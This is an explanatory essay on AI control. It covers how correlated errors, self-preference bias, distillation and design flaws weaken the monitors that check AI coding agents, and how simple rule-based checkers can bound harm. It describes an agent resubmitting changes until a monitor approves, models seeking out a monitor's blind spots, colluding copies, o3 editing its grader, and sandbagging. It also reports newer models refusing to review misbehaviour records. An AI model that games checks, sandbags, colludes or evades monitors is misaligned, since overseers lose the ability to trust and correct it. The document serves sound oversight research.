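Real methods may seldom reach the bottom row. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The 27 programs gave a positive one, and the negative example came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted the errors. A more modest result, which is easier to use, is that if two methods are equally good on average and all else is equal, a pair that uses both should fail together no more often than a pair that uses only one. This may not hold when the second method is worse, because a weak monitor with unusual strengths may miss more of the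 agent's failures than a strong monitor that resembles the agent. The shop might look for a method that is good and different, such as running each change against a copy of last month's orders instead of having another model read it.

### Correlation and the effective number of judges

Researchers often report the correlation between two systems' failures, ρ, which is 0 if the failures are independent. If both systems fail equally often and never apart, it is 1. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that two systems that each fail with a small probability p both fail with probability of about

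ρp + p²

This is close to the beta-factor formula, with ρ in place of β. Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 matters if the systems are reliable. If two systems each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a trillion inputs. At ρ = 0.01, they fail together about once in 100 million.

Correlations between real networks can be far higher. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation was about 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and still 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference. If two networks fail equally often and their failures correlate at 0.6, the second is wrong on at least 60% of the inputs the first gets wrong. Li, Sarna and Lin found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*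 (2025) that language models' errors correlate too.

A company may ask several AI judges to score a change and average their scores, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If n judges are equally noisy and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their average is (1+(n−1)ρ)/n times that of a single judge. Independent judges would bring it down to 1/n. The panel is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

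independent judges. Nine judges at ρ = 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8. However many more the company adds, the number never reaches 2, because its ceiling is 1/ρ.

The effective number describes the noise in an average score. It does not include errors that every judge makes in the same direction, such as a shared liking for tidy code, and it cannot be used to calculate the chance that all the judges miss a bad change. If each of the nine judges misses 5% of bad changes, raising 0.05 to the power 1.8 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.5%. But ρ = 0.5 could also mean that all nine reach one shared verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise. In that case they all miss about 2.5% of bad changes, more than five times as many. The chance that a bad change gets through also depends on whether the company holds a change after one objection or only when a majority object.

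### How many real failures a test needs

The shop could skip most of these calculations if it could measure the conditional miss rate directly. Suppose the monitor has caught all of N real failures. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this happening is (1−m)^N. The largest m that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/N, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the monitor catches all of 300 real failures, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

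The rule applies only to a perfect record. A single miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The rule also requires that the failures resemble future ones and that nothing important changes in the meantime. For ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues describe a cautious policy of treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. Under that policy, the shop would restart its count whenever the supplier updates either model.

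At one failure per 1,000 tasks, the agent needs about 300,000 tasks to produce 300 real failures, and someone other than the monitor has to find them. Neither the monitor's alarms nor customers' complaints provide a representative sample, because the alarms include only failures the monitor caught and the complaints include only those it missed. Engineers can avoid this bias by reading a random sample of all changes, approved or not, but they would have to read about 1,000 changes to find each failure.

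The shop most needs to know which of the two calculations at the start is closer to the truth. Even a small collection of real failures from past incidents could show this, provided that the engineers did not choose the incidents because the monitor had missed them. Among 30 such failures, a monitor with a 5% miss rate would miss one or two, and a monitor with a 50% miss rate would miss about fifteen.

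Testing becomes impractical for much rarer failures. To be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, a company needs about 46,000 demands without a failure. Engineers did run such a test for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

Testing two safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates takes far less data than testing them together, but it works only if they fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly find that, for the most demanding uses, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

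### When something chooses the inputs

All these estimates assume that future failures will resemble past ones. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs arrive at random from a distribution that stays the same. But unlike a failing pump, an attacker, or a model that works against its overseers, could seek out the cases that a monitor handles badly. The relevant figure is then the miss rate on the monitor's weakest inputs, not the average. In the example with easy and hard inputs, if someone could pick only hard ones, both programs would fail on 1% of inputs instead of 0.1%. If the attacker can find even one kind of input on which both always fail, the second program adds no protection.

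Selection can also happen without hostile intent. Suppose the shop's agent revises each rejected change and resubmits it until the monitor approves. If the change stays harmful and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of approval, the chance that it is approved within ten attempts is 40%. The shop should therefore count misses per task, not per submission, and send a change to an engineer after a second or third rejection. Training can have a similar effect over a longer period. If a developer rewards the agent for approved changes, the agent may learn to write the kinds of bad change that the monitor does not recognise, and a miss rate measured before the training would then be too low.

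The formulas here do not correct for deliberately chosen inputs. Where inputs could be chosen deliberately, the cautious value for the conditional miss rate is 1. P(harm) then equals the chance that the agent produces a harmful change, unless a barrier outside the calculation stops that change, such as a rule that the agent's account cannot issue refunds.

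## Measuring whether AI models make the same mistakes

When nobody is choosing the inputs, the shop's engineers can measure the conditional miss rate instead of assuming one. They can also find out how much of it comes from what the monitor shares with the agent. Most published work on shared mistakes measures something slightly different from what the shop needs, so it helps to understand the shop's own test first.

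### A test for a candidate monitor

1. Collect real failures of the guarded system. These can come from past incidents and from a random sample of the agent's work. A person or a reliable test decides which changes are bad, and the candidate monitor has no part in the decision.

2. Run the candidate on them exactly as it would run in production, with the same prompt and the same evidence. Include sound changes too, because a monitor that rejects everything has no misses. Set each candidate's threshold so that all of them raise false alarms equally often, and count refusals separately.

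3. Collect failures of matched difficulty from other models. The simplest way is to give several other models the tasks the agent failed and keep the changes that are also bad.

4. Compare the candidate's miss rates on the two sets, correct any measure of agreement for chance and accuracy, and report the uncertainty.

Suppose the engineers collect 100 bad changes written by the agent and 100 written by other models. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent misses 40 of the agent's changes and 25 of the other models'. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28. This suggests that the monitor is more likely to miss bad changes from its own model, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

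The shop only needs the miss rate on the agent's own failures to choose between monitors. The matched set helps explain that rate. If the monitor had missed 40 changes in both sets, its problem would be poor reviewing, and an equally poor reviewer from another company would probably do no better.

### A table of joint errors

Real failures are scarce, so the shop might begin with a simpler test. The agent's model and a candidate from another supplier both review the same 500 changes, which can come from any source but are known to be bad.

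| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model catches | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Agent's model misses | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The two reviewers give the same verdict on 415 changes, or 83%, but much of that agreement is due to chance. Independent reviewers with miss rates of 20% and 15% would agree on 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 71%. The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, which gives (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.41.

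The bottom row of errors matters more. The agent's model misses 100 bad changes, and the candidate also misses 45 of them. If their errors were independent, the candidate would miss about 15 of them, because it misses 15% of all the bad changes. With only 100 changes in this group, the 95% interval for the candidate's 45% miss rate runs from about 35% to 55%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relationship between miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between the misses:

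P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

In the table, ρ is about 0.42. If a third supplier offered a model that missed 30% of bad changes, but whose misses correlated with the agent's at only 0.2, the formula would give a joint miss rate of 9.7%, compared with 9.0% for the first candidate. This reviewer would protect the shop slightly less, despite being more independent, because it misses more bad changes overall.

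Labels are often the most expensive part of such a test, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs none. It gives two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The shop could ask both models whether a change accepts a certain foreign postcode and, separately, whether it rejects that postcode. The check can only set a lower limit on shared errors, because when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, they appear to agree on the truth.

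### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the 349-model leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on the 71-model leaderboard, where it would give 33%.

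A monitor that works out its own answer and objects when the agent's differs will miss an error only if it makes the same one. If it errs on half the questions the agent gets wrong, and 60% of those answers match the agent's, its miss rate is 30%, not 60%. Kim and colleagues found this effect of shared errors when they used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company.

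The researchers also examined what made pairs of models alike. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on errors, and a shared base architecture with 7.6. On the smaller one, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others 5.5 points more. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was not statistically significant. A few pairs were almost identical, with no public explanation. For example, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer who finds such a pair should ask both suppliers what their models were built from.

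Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. It has the same form as the correction applied to the table above:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

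c_obs is the chance that the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options and averaged over the questions. c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models that give the right option the same average probabilities as these two and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If both models give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on ten-option questions, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or about 0.644. An observed agreement of 0.74 then gives a similarity of about 0.27. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

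Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether the free-text answers of 39 models were correct. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is expected, since a good judge resembles other good models, which deserve higher scores. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on the multiple-choice version, 41% to 51%.

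Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each one's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers call their analysis of the causes preliminary. If the trend continues, a developer that upgrades both its agent and its monitor may see fewer failures overall, but its monitor may catch a smaller share of them.

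### How many votes a panel is worth

Several groups tested newer models in 2026, mostly by calculating the effective number of independent judges in a panel.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question. All nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Together, they were about as accurate as the best single model on this dataset and less accurate than the best single model on two others.

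Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their main panel paired each of five small open-weight models with two prompt styles. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies and were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. These three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

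| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

For two judges that each err on 8% of pairs, an error correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The estimate is rough because judges this accurate made only about 30 errors each on the 400 test pairs.

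Some of those errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every good judge appears to fail it, and the better the judges are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. Hossain and colleagues altered up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they report this for the small models, which make far more real errors. The shop should have someone reread every change that all its candidates appear to miss before concluding that they share a blind spot.

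Hard questions could also explain shared mistakes, since Eckhardt and Lee showed that they make even unrelated programs fail together. Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But that study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and questions that divide people are not necessarily hard for models. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors as the measure of difficulty, and the correlation among the leading models stayed almost the same. Their measure could still miss questions that are hard only for leading models. A monitor misses the failure whether it comes from a hard question or a shared blind spot. The cause still matters because a different training process might remove a blind spot but would not make a hard question easy.

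Two panels of models can also have the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members are wrong, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A company that relies on several monitors should therefore count the cases that all of them miss.

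Panels are not useless. The one in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members, despite being worth fewer than three independent judges.

### Whether a different developer's model helps

The evidence is mixed on whether a reviewer from another developer will fail on different cases, as companies often assume. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues predicted the same pattern before their experiment and found it on one dataset, but on another the correlation was slightly lower within families than across them. Among leading models, the correlation was 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Changing the style of the prompt made no difference.

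Pairing models from different families may help only slightly, even when it lowers the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a specific pair is far more informative than knowing which families the models come from.

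*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) seems to contradict the other studies. It measured how far models' answers deviated from the expected ones on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while the other models correlated with each other at about 0.90. With 62 tasks, the 0.12 result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so it does not rule out the moderate correlations found elsewhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation depends on the task, so a figure from forecasting or grammar is weak evidence about code review.

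The errors of strong and weak models differed more. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models correlated with those of small open-weight models at only 0.07. But the small models were wrong on about a third of all pairs. The formula for joint errors implies that a small model would still be wrong on roughly 43% of the cases that a leading model gets wrong, compared with about 50% for another leading model. It would also object to many sound answers. Low correlation is useful mainly when the weaker reviewer is accurate enough for its objections to be informative.

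### Favouring one's own work

Shared errors would be a problem even for a fair judge. A model may also rate work more highly because it wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models gave their own texts higher scores than human annotators thought they deserved, and that the effect grew in proportion to a model's ability to tell its own text from others'. The early experiments used tasks such as summarising news, which have no agreed right answer, so it was hard to tell whether a model was favouring its own text or correctly judging it to be better.

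Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models favor their own answers in mathematics, factual questions and code, which have checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven others. Most of their preference for their own answers was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model was right 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to favor their own answers more.

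An AI judge may choose its own wrong answer because it favors its own work, or because it cannot solve the problem and so cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Choosing this substitute cannot reflect a preference for the judge's own work. With this control, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. One Llama model had chosen its own inferior answer in 34% of cases on a reading test, but it chose other models' inferior answers even more often. For one Gemma model, however, 23 of the original 44 percentage points of bias remained.

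This is the same comparison as in the third step of the shop's test. Without it, the engineers might blame self-preference for misses caused by a hard task. The two studies disagree about whether longer reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the harmful preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence for this once they had added their control.

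Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers, but a monitor usually sees one action and must decide whether to allow it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models in this role, on code changes and on actions such as forwarding confidential emails. They had each model rate the same action in different contexts. In one version, the action appeared in a fresh session as material from a user. In others, it appeared in the conversation where the model had produced it.

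Monitors worked much better in a fresh session. They rated a randomly chosen good code change above a randomly chosen bad one 99% of the time in a fresh session, 92% when the rating came as a follow-up question, and 89% when the model wrote and rated the change in one response. In one of the security tests, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a dangerous change when it rated its own work in the same conversation. More reasoning did not reliably help.

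Telling a model in a fresh session that it had written the code changed its ratings only slightly, typically by less than half a point out of ten. For anyone designing a monitor, hiding the author's name is therefore unlikely to achieve much, while moving the review to a fresh session removes most of this particular bias. In terms of the five degrees of sameness, moving from the same running instance to another copy greatly reduces this bias, even though the copy has the same gaps in knowledge.

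Khullar and colleagues also found that the usual way of testing monitors can hide the problem. Monitors scored 99% in the same conversational formats when the code came from a different model. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on stored code from other models would have seen almost nothing wrong. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

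### Monitors trained on the guarded model's output

A developer who wants a monitor that is cheaper than the guarded model may train a smaller model on the guarded model's verdicts. This distillation can also pass on the guarded model's other traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *research sabotage in ml codebases*, which uses their work as a test case, gives the example of a teacher model prompted to like owls. A student model trained on unrelated number sequences from the teacher came to like owls too. Cloud and colleagues found that such traits passed mainly between models that shared a base model.

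Inspecting a monitor's training data is therefore not enough. If the guarded model has an unwanted tendency, such as tolerance for a certain shortcut, a monitor built on the same base might acquire it from examples that look harmless to any reader. Starting from a different base should make this much less likely, but the monitor can still learn errors that are visible in the data. If the guarded model labelled insecure code as safe, a monitor trained on those labels can learn to do the same whatever its base, so the labels for the most serious failures should come from people or tests. The experiment also does not show how readily a blind spot in code review would pass between models, because a preference for owls is much simpler. A distilled monitor needs the same test on the agent's real failures as any other monitor.

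### From exam questions to records of misbehaviour

Most of these experiments measured unintentional errors on questions with known answers. An agent's most serious failures are rare, may have no answer key, and could be deliberate, in which case the agent may try to hide them from the judge. How often two models make the same mistakes in mathematics may not predict whether they would both overlook the same concealed step in a long record. The shop should therefore not use the correlations in the table of panels in its risk calculation as if they had been measured on its agent.

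The October 2026 pilot by Hall and Thompson comes closer to the real task. It used MALT, a collection of records of AI agents working on programming and research tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the Hugging Face breach, had people label some of the records for misbehaviour. Some agents had cheated to get a better score. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its work so that its work always passed. Other agents had hidden their abilities, which is called sandbagging. Hall and Thompson asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the misbehaviour.

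With thresholds set so that the auditors flagged 5% of innocent records, the best of them caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging cases were staged, typically by instructing a model to do badly and then editing the instructions out of its written reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different or fewer traces.

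The rarer misbehaviour is, the more false alarms a 5% false-alarm rate produces for each real catch. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the pilot, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The ratio would be much worse for the shop if one in 1,000 of its changes were bad. A month of 10,000 changes would then contain about ten bad ones. An auditor that caught 80% of them would find eight and raise about 500 false alarms, so an engineer would have to read more than 60 flagged changes for each real problem. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not yet look feasible where people must catch nearly every case.

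Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the records. The researchers suspected a differently worded prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's original so the results would be comparable. A company that upgraded its auditor from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without testing it first could have ended up with a model that refused to do the audits.

The pilot did not test whether an auditor is more lenient towards models from its own company, a question Hall and Thompson have begun to study. A sound test would give auditors from several companies the same records. These would include misbehaviour by each company's models, with cases matched across companies for how hard they are to spot. If OpenAI's auditor missed more of the OpenAI cases than Anthropic's or Google's auditor did, but no more of the other cases, the likely cause would be something it shares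 with OpenAI's models.

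## Choosing what does the checking

Before the shop's engineers can test monitors on real failures, they have to decide which ones to try. The monitor could be another copy of the agent's model, a stronger model from the same family, another supplier's model, or a weaker model that the engineers have more reason to trust. It could also be a fixed program or a person.

### Monitors as capable as the agent

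A same-model monitor can follow nearly anything the agent writes, because it has the same skills. It is best at catching slips, such as a permission check the agent left out at the end of a long session, which a fresh copy that reads only the finished change may well spot. It is much worse at catching mistakes that come from the training it shares with the agent. When it misses a mistake of either kind, the records contain no warning. The shop already pays for the model, so the main extra cost is a second run for each change.

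The copy does need a fresh session. In a simulated office where models handled confidential email, Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh session, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Opposite swings were five to ten times rarer.

A stronger model from the same family can also catch errors beyond the agent's ability, such as a rare timing fault between two processes. It still comes from the same supplier and probably shares much of the training data. Like a copy of the agent, it gives no sign when it misses an error. Each review costs more and takes longer, and a company whose agent already runs on the best available model has no stronger model to buy. An upgrade can also make a monitor worse, as with the newer Claude models that refused to audit records of misbehaviour. The shop should therefore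 rerun its stored set of agent failures whenever the model changes.

If the checking is done by another supplier's model, the two roles no longer share weights or an account, although the measured error correlations suggest that they will still share many blind spots. The shop has to pay for a second contract and send its code to a second company, which some customers or regulators may not allow. Failures are a little easier to detect because the two models disagree more often. If the monitor flagged 4% of changes before an update and flags 1% afterward, someone should find out why.

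### The case for a weaker model

So far we have treated the monitor's errors as accidents, but some researchers also worry about models that would work against their overseers on purpose. Khullar and colleagues summarise earlier work on the possibility of copies of a powerful model cooperating instead of reporting each other. A company can take this seriously without believing that its agent is hostile. If it cannot rule out deliberate misbehaviour by the agent, it has the same reason to doubt a copy used as the monitor, and testing that copy on the agent's honest mistakes reveals little about how it would treat deliberate ones.

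Developers can avoid this doubt by using a trusted model. To fail on purpose without its overseers noticing, a model has to understand its situation, plan ahead and behave well whenever people test it. Developers can test for these abilities, and a model that clearly lacks them is unlikely to be deceiving anyone, whatever tendencies its training produced. For the trusted model, developers therefore usually pick a weaker one, often an older model with a long record of use.

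The word "trusted" refers only to intent. A trusted model can miss a security hole because the code is too complicated for it, or accept a false explanation that a stronger model would have questioned. It may also share flaws with the agent if both descend from the same base model. It is cheap to run, but engineers have to handle its false alarms. If they often overturn its objections, that is a visible sign of trouble. A more dangerous sign, and one that is easier to overlook, is that the monitor approves long, difficult changes as readily as short ones.

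The gap also widens each time the shop upgrades the agent and keeps the old monitor. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This is likely to hurt weak monitors at least as much as strong ones.

### Capability against independence

A simple calculation shows what the shop gives up with either kind of model. Let u be the share of the agent's bad changes that a monitor understands well enough to judge, and let s be the share of those on which it makes the same mistake as the agent. If it catches the rest, its catch rate is

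u(1 − s)

Suppose a strong model from the agent's family understands 95% of the bad changes but misses 30% of those because it repeats the agent's mistake. It catches about 67% of all bad changes. A small model from a different family understands only 60% and misses 10% of those for the same reason, so it catches 54%. The strong model is the better monitor, even though it repeats the agent's mistake at three times the small model's rate. It would catch fewer bad changes than the small model if that rate rose above about 43%.

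The engineers would measure the catch rate directly instead of estimating u and s, but the formula shows why no model is the best checker for everything. Both u and s depend on the kind of failure. A small model may understand almost every change that deletes a permission check but almost no changes to how the database handles simultaneous orders. For deliberate failures, s could be close to 1 for a copy of the agent, so the copy would catch almost none of them even if it understood the changes better than the small model did.

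A fixed program is at one extreme of this trade-off. For a rule that refuses refunds above $200, u is 1 and s is practically 0 when the failure is an oversized refund, but u is 0 for nearly all other failures, such as errors in code.

### Simple checkers in safety engineering

Engineers have long put simple checkers around systems they cannot fully verify. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this design is common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants, and it limits how much of the system needs a high level of trust.

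One version is the safety bag. IEC (2000), the part of IEC 61508 that catalogues techniques, defines it as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification. Its only job is to ensure that the main computer's actions are "safe, not necessarily correct". If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer must return the system to a safe one.

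*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype for ELEKTRA, an Austrian electronic interlocking system. An interlocking prevents railway signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. The prototype contained roughly 100 to 200 safety rules, which people in the 1980s regarded as artificial intelligence. Such rules can prevent a collision without specifying which train should go first, so they would allow a very bad timetable.

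The Simplex architecture adds a fallback. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program but allows it only to rearrange items, not to add, delete or alter them. It then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct however bad the fast program is, and Sha points out that even a human could replace the fast program.

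Both restrictions matter. If the system checked only the order, the fast program could return an empty list and pass.

A physical system often has no equivalent of a correctly sorted list, because nobody can tell in advance whether a complex controller's command is the best one. It is enough to know that the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. The Simplex decision module rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where this is true, and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the older laws can handle.

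Engineers then have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the engineers expect. For the shop's refund limit, this means the agent cannot edit the limit, the check runs before any money leaves, and a malformed request from the agent does not crash the check.

Mehmood (2021) notes that the original Simplex design requires engineers to trust both the decision module and the simple controller. Mehmood's variant, Black-Box Simplex, doesn't require them to trust either controller. While the system is running, the decision module checks a sequence of fallback commands and keeps that sequence ready. The shop could copy the idea by testing, before it releases a new version of its website, that it can restore the previous one.

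### When the complex part can override the checker

Engineers of self-driving cars call the same arrangement a doer and a checker. The doer plans the route and steers, and the checker stops anything unsafe. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* that designers often undermine this arrangement by letting the doer override the checker.

Designers may let the doer override the checker because simple checkers are strict. A checker might require a wide margin around every obstacle to keep its calculations simple, and so block the car from a narrow alley that it could safely drive through. But if the doer can classify such a case as safe, a faulty doer can classify anything as safe. The override can also be less obvious. Some designs activate the checker only when the doer stops sending a regular "alive" signal, but a timer may keep sending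 that signal after most of the doer's software has crashed.

Koopman and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the doer knows every detail of the design and tries to cause the worst harm possible. If it could succeed, the doer is relevant to safety and needs the same careful development as the checker. A design would fail this test if an "urgent" flag let the shop's agent skip the refund limit, or if the agent could issue both refunds and discount codes but the checker limited only refunds.

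### How a checker can bound a component nobody can verify

If a design passes this test, the safety argument no longer depends on how the agent behaves. Every action has to pass the checker, which allows only actions that meet a stated condition, and that condition rules out the harm. The shop can therefore set the agent's failure rate to 1 when calculating P(harm), as if the agent were always trying to issue a bad refund. The remaining risk is that the checker fails.

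Safety standards use this argument. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that, under IEC 61508, engineers can treat a learned component as unrelated to safety if an independent monitor protects against its failures. They must first analyse common-cause and cascading failures between the two and remove the causes. The monitor must then meet the safety rating the learned component would have needed.

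The agent's mistakes become a reliability problem. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that this is usually much easier to manage, because reliability seldom demands such rigorous evidence. An agent that keeps asking for oversized refunds will annoy customers and staff, but it won't empty the account. The drawback, they note, is that a monitor of an AI's output discards any action it cannot recognise as acceptable, even one that is better than the conventional choice.

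A company can sometimes give the AI more freedom by monitoring the state of the system it controls instead of checking each output, and intervening only when that system approaches a limit. This works for a chemical tank that heats up slowly, but not for payments, which may be impossible to recover once sent.

Another way to make a checker less restrictive is to have the complex system supply evidence that a simple program can check. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to self-driving cars, with a runtime monitor that belongs to a small trusted base. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the project, explains that finding a solution can take far more work than checking one. In the shop, the agent could attach an order number to each refund request, and the checker would look up the order instead of judging the agent's reasons.

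### The safety condition has to fit into a rule

All of this depends on a condition that people can write down and a program can test, such as a payment limit. The shop might allow no refund larger than the original order, none above $200 without an engineer's approval, and no more than $2,000 in unapproved refunds a day. The checker needs only the amount, the order and the day's total, all of which it can read from the payment service. The daily limit stops the agent from splitting a large refund into many small ones. As long as the checker works, the shop loses at most $2,000 a day through unapproved refunds, however the agent fails.

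A speed limit for a delivery robot works similarly, since a sensor can measure speed without relying on the robot's planning software. But the rule covers only what it specifies. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses automatic emergency braking, a simple guard that engineers can verify for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. It does nothing about other hazards, and it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

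The checker must also receive the right information. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives this requirement an exact form. Let w be a possible state of the world, let obs(w) be what the checker can observe in that state, and let A(w) mean that the action is acceptable there. A checker is sound if it never approves an unacceptable action. The most permissive sound checker approves an observation o only when

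A(w) is true for every possible w with obs(w) = o

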